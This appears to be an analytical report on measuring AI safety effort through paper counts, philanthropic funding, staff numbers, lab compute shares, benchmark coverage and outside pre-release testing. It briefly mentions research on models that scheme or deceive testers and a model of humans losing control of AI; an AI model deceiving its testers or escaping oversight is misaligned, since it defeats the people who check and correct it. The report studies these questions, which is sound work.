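The most likely explanation is that the narrower definitions limit safety to work on powerful models, which barely existed in 2019. Silva explicitly classes research on aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable systems" as safety, and puts robustness and explanation for narrower models in a separate class called reliability. Suppose that in both 2019 and 2025, eight in every 100 papers study how attackers can fool an AI system. All eight are about image classifiers in 2019, but six are about language models in 2025. A keyword search for attacks would find 8% in both years. A count that follows Silva's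 rule would rise from zero to 6%, even though the share of research on attacks stayed the same.

Which count is better depends on the question. The narrow definition is better for finding out whether researchers are studying the dangers of today's most capable models, and far more of them now are. The broad definition is better for finding out whether AI researchers pay more attention to failures than they used to, and Stanford's data show little change. Older safety research was often about other kinds of systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that a significant portion of safety research concerned safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without making dangerous mistakes.

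The definition of "safety" is also politically contested. Semafor's article on ETO's first count, *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, says that widening the term beyond existential risks to include problems such as bias had drawn both criticism and praise. Silva argues for a broad definition, saying the narrow one treats racism as a lesser problem. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers in that sample mention race, and none makes it a central topic. This is partly because each paper could have only one class, and a paper mainly about racial bias would go under ethics. But that rule doesn't so easily explain why only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

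### Crowded topics and neglected ones

The total number of safety papers can grow while some important subjects still have none. In the tracker, nearly three-quarters of all safety papers fall into four areas. The largest is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. The others are alignment training (457), resistance to adversarial attacks (298) and red-teaming (286), in which researchers try to make a model misbehave.

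The areas closest to oversight are much smaller, with 55 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, 53 on monitoring and 34 on models that scheme or deceive. Control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, has nine papers in eight years, and biological risk has three. Low counts partly reflect where people publish, because the tracker covers only papers accepted by the three conferences. According to the post describing the tracker, much safety research appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. Showing that a topic is neglected would require checking those too.

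To find research on AI systems already in use, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities had published between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from a language model, they classed 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research. After adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at the companies or universities, they found that this research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Much of it was about models before their release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas the study considers high-risk in deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

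These percentages are probably too low, because they come from short lists of keywords. Strauss and colleagues looked for papers on medicine by searching titles and abstracts for hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, which might miss a paper about doctors and patients. The list for harmful influence on users covered its topic better, with terms for sycophancy, addictive features and persuasion, but it still found the equivalent of only six company papers and 16 university papers. Strauss and colleagues also had two language models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and only around 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use.

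One reason for the shortage is that the companies hold the logs showing how people use their models and what goes wrong, while outside researchers have to work from press reports and the few chat records that become public. This matters for oversight because a model can behave differently once someone connects it to other software or gives it new instructions. But the data stop in March 2025, so they miss any later research on AI agents.

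### Research that the counts miss or misjudge

Companies do not publish all their research. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that the company was withholding papers for competitive reasons, and that its staff had also moved toward building products. Withholding papers could raise or lower safety's share of publications. If a company published 90 capability papers and 10 safety papers each year, then began withholding half of the capability papers, safety's share would rise from 10% to 18% without any new safety research.

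Databases also miss work that companies do publish. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a large open catalog of research and one of ETO's sources, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. In ETO's ranking of companies by number of safety articles, the German engineering firm Robert Bosch is eighth with 93, while neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is in the top ten. The ranking is reasonable given that ETO's definition of safety includes the robustness of any AI system, but it is a poor guide to who works on the risks of frontier models.

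Relabeling is harder to detect, because the language models classify papers by title and abstract, where researchers present their work most attractively. Once safety becomes fashionable, a researcher can describe the same project in safety terms. Conferences change their labels as well. The dblp listing of AAAI conference papers, *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), includes a paper on explainable AI in a special track on AI alignment, though the tracker would probably put that paper in another class.

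The tracker also shows that newcomers account for most of the growth. In 2019, five of its nine safety papers had a known connection to an established safety organization or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. These counts are somewhat low because the search covered only a fixed list of organizations. Perhaps safety has become a normal subject for machine-learning researchers, which would be good news, or perhaps many of them have only adopted its vocabulary. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of the papers with what the same authors were writing five years earlier.

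Some papers advance both safety and capability. Training a model to follow its users' intentions, for example, makes it less likely to do harm and also makes it a better product. A paper on such a technique doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between safety and capability, but the tracker gives each paper a single class, so all 457 papers on alignment training count fully as safety. Strauss and colleagues think commercial interests steer company research toward alignment and evaluation work that also improves performance. Scores on some safety benchmarks also mostly track general capability.

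Counts give every paper equal weight, and weighting papers by citations is one way to correct for this. The average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, according to ETO. Weighting by citations can also change which institutions seem important. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues used, Carnegie Mellon University had 878 papers on generative AI, averaging 19 citations each, while Anthropic had 62, averaging 131. But citations measure attention from other researchers, and a widely cited safety method may still fail in use. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, so very few tested whether people were any safer. Paper counts will also become a weaker sign of human effort as AI systems do more of the research.

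### Is safety research falling behind?

The counts support the claim that safety is a small part of AI research. Safety papers make up around 2–3% of AI research by ETO's broad definition, and around 8% of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences by the tracker's narrow definition. But nobody has shown what share would be enough, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every risk.

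Counts of research papers don't support the claim that safety research is growing more slowly than AI research. The least favorable result is Stanford's, in which responsible AI's share of conference papers stayed flat while the conferences grew more than fourfold in six years. The gap in absolute numbers did widen, which can happen even when the smaller field grows faster. In the tracker, non-safety papers outnumbered safety papers by 2,683 in 2019 and by 10,761 in 2025.

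Comparing safety research with capabilities is harder, because the rest of AI research is a poor measure of capability. ETO estimates that roughly a tenth of English-language AI research has a medical application. A paper on reading X-rays adds to the total that ETO compares safety research with, but does little to make frontier models more powerful. The work that does make them more powerful happens largely inside a few companies, and much of it is never published.

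Comparing growth rates doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the measure of capability. The tracker's count of safety papers doubled about every 11 months between 2019 and 2025, and ETO's count doubled about every two and a half years between 2018 and 2023. Both rates look slow compared with the growth in METR's time horizon but fast compared with the growth in Epoch AI's index.

Publication dates might be more useful than paper counts. Researchers could record when someone first demonstrated a particular failure, such as a model deceiving its testers, and how many months passed before anyone published a remedy that other groups found to work. This lag would be similar to the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its patch. Experts would have to judge which remedies work, and they couldn't do that from titles and abstracts.

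## What do money and staff numbers show?

Philanthropists gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025, and about 1,100 people worked on it full time. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety. All three figures are rough, and none covers the whole field. Still, papers, tests and enforcement require money and staff first, so these numbers can show a change in effort before the results appear.

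### Philanthropic money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, is the fullest list of funders. Manifund, a grant-making platform, used public grant databases, job postings and private messages, and made its own estimates where funders publish nothing.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its plan for all catastrophic risks |
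| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from $130M of grants it was finalizing in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring materials since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its stated maximum, which includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grants recommended in its main round |
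| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Mostly estimates |
| Sum | $566M | $1,852M | |

The 2025 sum is the more reliable of the two, because most of it comes from published grants. Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, accounts for 72% of that sum. Manifund doesn't know how much Coefficient gave in unpublished grants.

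Most of the 2026 total is money that funders plan to give. By November, Coefficient's public lists for the year showed $287 million, and Manifund knew of about $240 million more that the lists left out. The total would be about $1.13 billion, still twice the 2025 figure, if Coefficient gave nothing more this year and we excluded the OpenAI Foundation because it has not published its safety grants. The table also counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

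Foundations don't always pay out the money they plan to give. According to Manifund, the Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived. By late September, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its causes and approved over $750 million in grant agreements, but had paid out nearly $200 million. A fair comparison of two years of giving therefore uses amounts from the same stage (announced, approved or paid) for both.

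Spending on capabilities is growing at least as fast. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI. If all the plans in the table are carried out, safety giving will also roughly triple, but the gap between it and OpenAI's computing spending will grow from about $16 billion to $48 billion.

Future funding for AI safety may depend on the success of the companies that safety work is meant to scrutinize. TNW, a technology news site, cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that would provide $37 billion a year, though for all causes and not just safety. If AI companies lost half their value, much of this money would disappear, perhaps while investors were pressing the companies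 to cut costs.

### Public institutes

Governments publish limited information about the money and staff of their AI institutes, and the available figures are old. In 2023, Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024, the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British sum was for more than one year, so the gap in annual funding is somewhat smaller than the gap between these figures.

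*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that the British institute has 75 staff, 50 of them technical, while the EU AI Office has 50 and the American center has 10. These are an outsider's guesses from about a year ago. In 2025 the European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, but that included people who promote AI in industry and research. The Commission's figure is the better measure of the office's size, and the post's is the better estimate of how many people there oversee AI.

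Outside money makes the institutes' resources harder to add up. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Manifund. Adding the fund to both the institute's resources and the companies' safety spending would count it twice. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That figure presumably reflects NVIDIA's prices, and might be lower if it were based on what the chips cost to make.

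Staff and budget figures are also weak evidence of whether an institute can use those resources, because it needs access to models and the freedom to publish what it finds.

### Counting safety researchers

The forum post estimates a worldwide total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as one. About 600 do technical research and 500 work on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. For each organization, the author looked at its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, then made what the author calls an intuitive guess.

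The total is probably too low. It leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. The post lists just 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and one reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. Another reader noticed that the post gave higher estimates of technical researchers in earlier years than its 2022 version had, and inferred that the true number now might be 50–100% higher than the post's figure, or 900 to 1,200 instead of 600. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) makes a rough estimate of safety staff in the industry and concludes that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

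The growth rate of safety staff is even less certain than the total. The post's model estimates that technical staff grow 21% a year, but it assumes that every organization has had its present staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers since it began in 2010, so it contributes no growth. The post's totals rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year, but the later list covers more organizations. One reader put the growth of capabilities research at 30–40% a year. Safety staff might therefore be growing more slowly than capability staff or at about the same rate.

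### What laboratories disclose

Most frontier research happens inside companies, so their own allocations matter more than outside grants. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that frontier labs report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. It also gives Anthropic's figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from July 13 to 20, safety work used an estimated 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and research done by AI itself used about 12%.

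One week may not be typical, since a single large training run could change the shares. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels and that Anthropic plans its computing as one pool without assigning it to individual workloads.

Even so, 6% of a very large budget is a lot of money. According to figures Gan takes from Anthropic's October filing to go public, the company spent $5.56 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. If research used all of that 73%, safety computing cost about $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. The real figure is lower, because the 73% includes free users and internal use. But even half that annual amount would be close to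 everything philanthropists gave in 2025.

The safety share also depends on what counts as safety and the total it is divided by. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they allocate computing and have independent auditors verify the figures. In its hypothetical example, 64% of computing goes to capability research, 4% to other research such as safety, and 4% to classifiers that screen for misuse. Safety is then 4% of all computing, 8% if the classifiers count, or about 6% of research computing (4 out of 68).

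Auditors would also need a way to tell safety research from capability research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid limits. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as safety. A safety share calculated with such a definition would be deliberately low, while a company's own figure is more likely to overstate its safety work.

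Outside checks have limits too. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. As a result, readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

Without disclosures, outsiders can try to infer a company's priorities from what it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of research from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It warns against comparing DeepMind with the other two, because DeepMind's titles came from an index of papers and the others' from company websites. The share of titles about safety also doesn't measure the share of staff working on it, since one project may take two people a month and another fifty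 people a year.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. It set up a "Superalignment" team to do the work. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never provided the promised 20%.

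The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had in mid-2023, not of what it had later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If OpenAI had reserved a fifth of its 2023 capacity for safety, it would have fallen to about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. To be useful, a pledge of this kind has to state whether the percentage applies to a fixed amount or a growing one.

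### One numerator, three denominators

Published ratios of safety spending to AI spending differ by orders of magnitude, mainly because people divide by different kinds of AI spending. The table compares the $566 million that philanthropists gave in 2025 with three of them.

| Compared with | Amount | Safety giving as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI capital spending | $1.4 trillion a year | 0.04% |
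| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | $12.4 billion | 4.6% |
| Research staff at the same companies (assumed) | $3 billion | 19% |

The largest share is more than 460 times the smallest, though the amount spent on safety is the same in all three rows.

The first denominator comes from *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), which cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Dividing by five gives $1.4 trillion a year. That is an average for future years, and spending in 2025 was lower, so 0.04% is too small for that year. Most of the money will pay for data centers and chips, many of which will serve customers, so there is little reason to expect safety research to grow in proportion to all of this spending.

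The second is closer to the work that makes models more capable. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $16.7 billion on computing in 2025, and Gan cites an estimate that about half went to research. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on training models at $4.1 billion. The sum leaves out Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories, and including them would lower the percentage.

Neither company publishes its research payroll, so the third denominator assumes that the two together employ 3,000 researchers at $1 million each, including shares, for a total of $3 billion. Anthropic's expenses allow a rough check. They totaled about $9.7 billion in 2025. If training was 60% of its computing costs, as another estimate cited by Gan suggests, computing came to about $6.8 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for all staff and everything else. The $3 billion payroll figure for the two companies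 is plausible but could easily be wrong by half.

Changing what counts as safety money can matter as much. The table compares outside donations with the companies' internal budgets but leaves out their own safety work. Including Anthropic's safety computing alone, at the rate estimated above, could more than double the numerator. Without making an arithmetic error, a critic could get a tiny percentage by dividing philanthropic grants by global capital spending, and a company could get a large one by dividing everything it calls safety by its research payroll.

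The most informative ratio for judging whether companies neglect safety compares a company's safety research with its capability research in the same year and the same unit. Anthropic's 6% figure comes closest to this ratio.

### Is a third enough?

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is well below that, but the figures aren't quite comparable because the 6% is a share of computing, while the proposal covers whole budgets, including salaries, and counts ethical use as well as safety. If Anthropic kept its capability computing constant, it would need about eight times as much safety computing to reach a third of the total (47 / (47 + 94) = 1/3).

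A company could also reach a third largely by doing less capability research. In a second example from Larsen and Dean, capability research falls from 64% of all computing to 19%, and safety and similar research rises from 4% to 11%. The share of research computing that goes to safety and similar research grows about sixfold, from 6% to 37%, even though the amount less than triples. Slowing capability research may itself reduce risk, but reports should give absolute amounts so that readers can tell what changed.

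The one-third proposal is a judgment about priorities, not a calculation of how much safety work would prevent a disaster. Gan attempts such a calculation with an economic model, which divides one laboratory's computing among capability research, safety research and customers during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed, capability research gets 50%, safety 5% and customers 45%, and the chance that people lose control of AI is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates.

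The danger at any moment depends on how capable AI is, how fast it is improving and how much safety knowledge the laboratory has built up:

danger per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−H)

Here h is the monthly danger from having AI at a given level, k is the danger of each step upward, S is safety knowledge and H is the total danger over the whole period. Slower progress gives S more time to grow but adds months of exposure to h. Safety research has diminishing returns. Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

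A regulator in the model can take away 11.5% of the services customers would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Using those resources to hold safety's share of computing at 15% throughout cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Shifting more of them to safety early works better, because knowledge gained early gives protection for longer. The best such plan starts with more than a third of all computing devoted to safety, returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability, and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51%.

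H therefore drops from 1.39 to 0.71, so the plan removes nearly half of the accumulated danger. If the starting chance is 25% instead, the same kind of plan cuts it to 14%, which again removes nearly half of the accumulated danger. The model's main result is this proportional cut, because the starting level is an assumption. The cut also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a productivity that would make a 12-month pause at the start lower the chance from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project had given 40% as the risk if developers had to make a convincing case that their systems were safe, and Gan assumed that it also applied to a pause.

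Gan mainly asks who should give up the computing. Taking it from customers reduces their services but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that research will free up when it ends. With the baseline numbers, customers are the better source if they can use more than 63.5% of all computing once the research is finished. Otherwise, capability research should give up some too.

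The answer reverses if capability research starts with more than about 64% of computing, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Anthropic's figure of 73% is above that level, so Gan concludes that the company should take any extra safety computing from capability research. But the 73% includes computing for free users and internal use, so the share for research alone could be below 64%.

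The model includes only one regulated laboratory and represents its rivals by a 12-month limit on any delay. It also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, perhaps because such systems would help align their successors. In one test that drops this assumption, a constant plan with the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%. The 51% figure should therefore not be quoted as a forecast of what more safety spending would achieve.

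### When AI does the research

Headcount is a useful measure of research effort only if researchers get through similar amounts of work each year, which is no longer true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company hands a growing share of AI development to its own systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Gan's paper has one human author, who used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the draft.

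OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, shows that this help is uneven. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A laboratory could therefore need far fewer people for one kind of research but almost as many as before for another.

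Teams of the same size can now differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much AI they can afford. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, as much as a high salary. Giving the same amount to each of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount would cost about $360 million, nearly two-thirds of that year's philanthropic giving.

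AI can speed up safety research as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For problems like these, where researchers can test whether a fix worked, spending on computing may achieve more than spending on staff.

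Deciding which research is worth doing seems to be harder for AI. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which one experts had preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, which did no better. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

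This difference could widen the gap between capability and safety even if both fields get the same AI tools. If AI can do a share p of the work k times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose AI does the work researchers hand over to it ten times as fast as they would. If capability researchers can hand over 95% of their work, because test scores quickly show what helps, they would work 6.9 times as fast overall. If safety researchers can hand over only 80%, because people have to judge whether a result really makes a model safer, they would work 3.6 times as fast. The ratio of safety staff to capability staff would stay the same, but safety's share of the work done would fall by nearly half. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real figures for the two fields.

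### What an input measure can prove

Money and staff figures can show whether a company or funder kept a promise, provided the promise had a clear denominator. They can also show neglect. If nobody funds a certain kind of test and no company does it in-house, nobody is running it. Because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another, a consistent series of figures from one company would show how its priorities change, which is harder to learn from its public statements.

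However, high spending doesn't prove that anyone is safer. Estimating safety from spending and staff numbers requires knowing how much risk each extra dollar or researcher removes, which Gan had to assume. Gan suggests measuring how fast particular kinds of safety work reduce assessed danger, instead of counting publications or evaluations. A laboratory could start small by doubling the computing for one safeguard, keeping everything else the same, and recording how many more attacks the safeguard stops.

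## How much of what AI can do is covered by safety testing?

Testing is one of the main things that safety money and staff pay for. Evaluation coverage measures how far that testing reaches. It is the share of relevant models, risks or capabilities that someone has tested for safety, by a stated standard:

coverage = items tested to the standard / all relevant items

Nobody has a complete list of what needs testing, so the share covered depends heavily on what is counted. It also depends on what counts as testing. One company might ask a model ten questions about explosives while another spends a month trying to get past its safeguards, and both could report that they had tested the model.

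### What to divide by

The share of frontier models tested is a more useful measure of coverage than the share of all models released, because most other models are weaker than ones somebody has already tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. That would be a tiny share of all models released in those years, but a much larger share of frontier models, because AISI chose systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

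Coverage can also be measured against the risks that a developer names in its own policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's tests, summarizes three such risks: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, which means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic assessed all three, so its coverage was 3 out of 3. METR, which tested the same model from outside, assessed only AI research, so its coverage was 1 out of 3. This measure can show whether a company followed its own policy, but not whether the policy was broad enough, because a developer can reach full coverage by naming fewer risks.

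The list of languages and uses to test is much longer. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common sense when the questions were in a regional dialect. If accuracy can fall that far, a safety test in English may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other languages. A study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, an AI companion app, identified six categories of harm, including verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. Stanford HAI notes that most safety frameworks leave out harms from an ongoing relationship with a chatbot.

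Models that only a company's own staff use are the hardest to count, because outsiders usually don't know they exist. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 2026, and Anthropic released the model on November 9. A list of released models would have left it out for at least 47 days, when Anthropic could already have been using it internally.

Total coverage is the product of the coverage of models, risks and languages. Suppose a tester covers 80% of frontier models and tests each one for half the risks in a tenth of the languages. It could truthfully report covering 80% of models, but it has tested only 4% of the combinations (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1). Many of the untested combinations don't matter. For example, a model that can't give useful information about viruses in English is unlikely to do so in Slovenian. But a safeguard that works in English might fail in Slovenian,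 so a tester would need a reason for each combination it skips.

### The benchmark tables in the AI Index

The *AI Index Report 2026* contains the data for a simple worked example. Stanford HAI listed nine capability benchmarks, which test skills such as answering graduate-level science questions and repairing software, and nine responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover subjects such as bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. For seven well-known models, it marked which benchmarks the developer had published results for. Each table therefore has 63 cells, and counting the filled ones gives two fractions:

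| Model | Capability benchmarks (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Developers filled about seven times as many cells in the capability table as in the responsible-AI table. Claude Opus 4.5 accounts for most of the filled responsible-AI cells. Without it, developers filled 28 of 54 capability cells (52%) and 2 of 54 responsible-AI cells (4%), a ratio of 14 to 1. Three of the seven models have results for three or fewer capability benchmarks, so the capability table is also less full than Stanford HAI's statement that "almost all" frontier developers report such results would suggest.

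A model with an empty cell may still have been tested. Stanford HAI points out that developers run their own evaluations, hire or assign people to attack their models, and test alignment, but rarely publish the results on benchmarks that other companies use. The 8% therefore measures how well outsiders can compare models on safety, and it puts only a very loose lower limit on how much testing took place. A filled cell shows only that the developer published a score, which might be a bad one.

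The ages of the tests also affect the comparison. The capability table includes recent tests, such as a 2025 mathematics competition, while most of the responsible-AI benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier. Developers tend to stop reporting tests that have become too easy or that they have replaced with their own. If Stanford HAI had chosen nine capability tests as old as the responsible-AI ones, more cells in the capability table might have been empty. I expect a large difference would remain, but the factor of seven is not a reliable measure of neglect.

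Outside organizations do little to fill the gaps in safety testing. The best-known public testing platforms, including Epoch AI's benchmarking hub, mostly measure reasoning, coding and mathematics. This is partly because fairness is hard to test in a standard way, since a good measure for hiring software may be useless for medical diagnosis. Tests of resistance to misuse are easier to standardize, but developers still differ widely in whether and how they report the results.

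### Did companies become less open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models, including how they test them. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. These averages don't measure the same thing, though Stanford HAI takes the drop in 2025 as a sign that AI companies grew less transparent.

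Much of the rise in 2024 came from a new way of collecting information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first edition relied on what companies had already published, while the second asked companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in these reports.

In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes new topics and a higher bar for several old ones, so a company that disclosed exactly as much as before could lose points. The researchers also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine averaged about 49:

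(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) / 9 ≈ 49

The newcomers therefore account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which seems too large a drop for stricter scoring alone to explain, since IBM rose to 95 under the same rules. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* tells readers to keep the changed criteria in mind. Scoring the same nine companies in both years on only the unchanged indicators would show how much openness they lost.

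The index's findings about testing are more useful for judging evaluation coverage than its average. Wan and colleagues found that developers usually evaluate their main models extensively but often publish too little for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some developers let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much any overlap raised the scores.

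### Outside testing before release

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, after allowing six months for GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced those models. The clearest records for 2026 cover Anthropic's models, because METR publishes a summary of each of its tests. METR accessed the models through an API, the connection that customers' software uses.

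| Model | Date of METR's summary | What METR had | What METR ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | API access and a little information from Anthropic | 38 software tasks and an open-ended research task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | API access for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | A small number of research and reasoning tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | API access for 10 business days | Five tasks |
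| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | API access, a questionnaire and an interview | Tasks including a contest to train a small language model quickly |

Ten business days is longer than the "days" of the 2025 reports but far shorter than six months. The scope was also narrow. METR (2026) tried to determine whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but did not try to assess the model's alignment or Anthropic's compliance with its own policy.

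These tests were also only partly independent. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the 212 benchmark scores, and supplemented this with its own tests. METR was not paid for its work on Mythos 5.2, which removes one reason to please the company, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR (2026) approved the final text. METR also tested an early version, so the test didn't cover any changes Anthropic made in the following seven weeks.

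AISI's access is less secure. It has no legal power to make companies share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains, and changing that would take legislation. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

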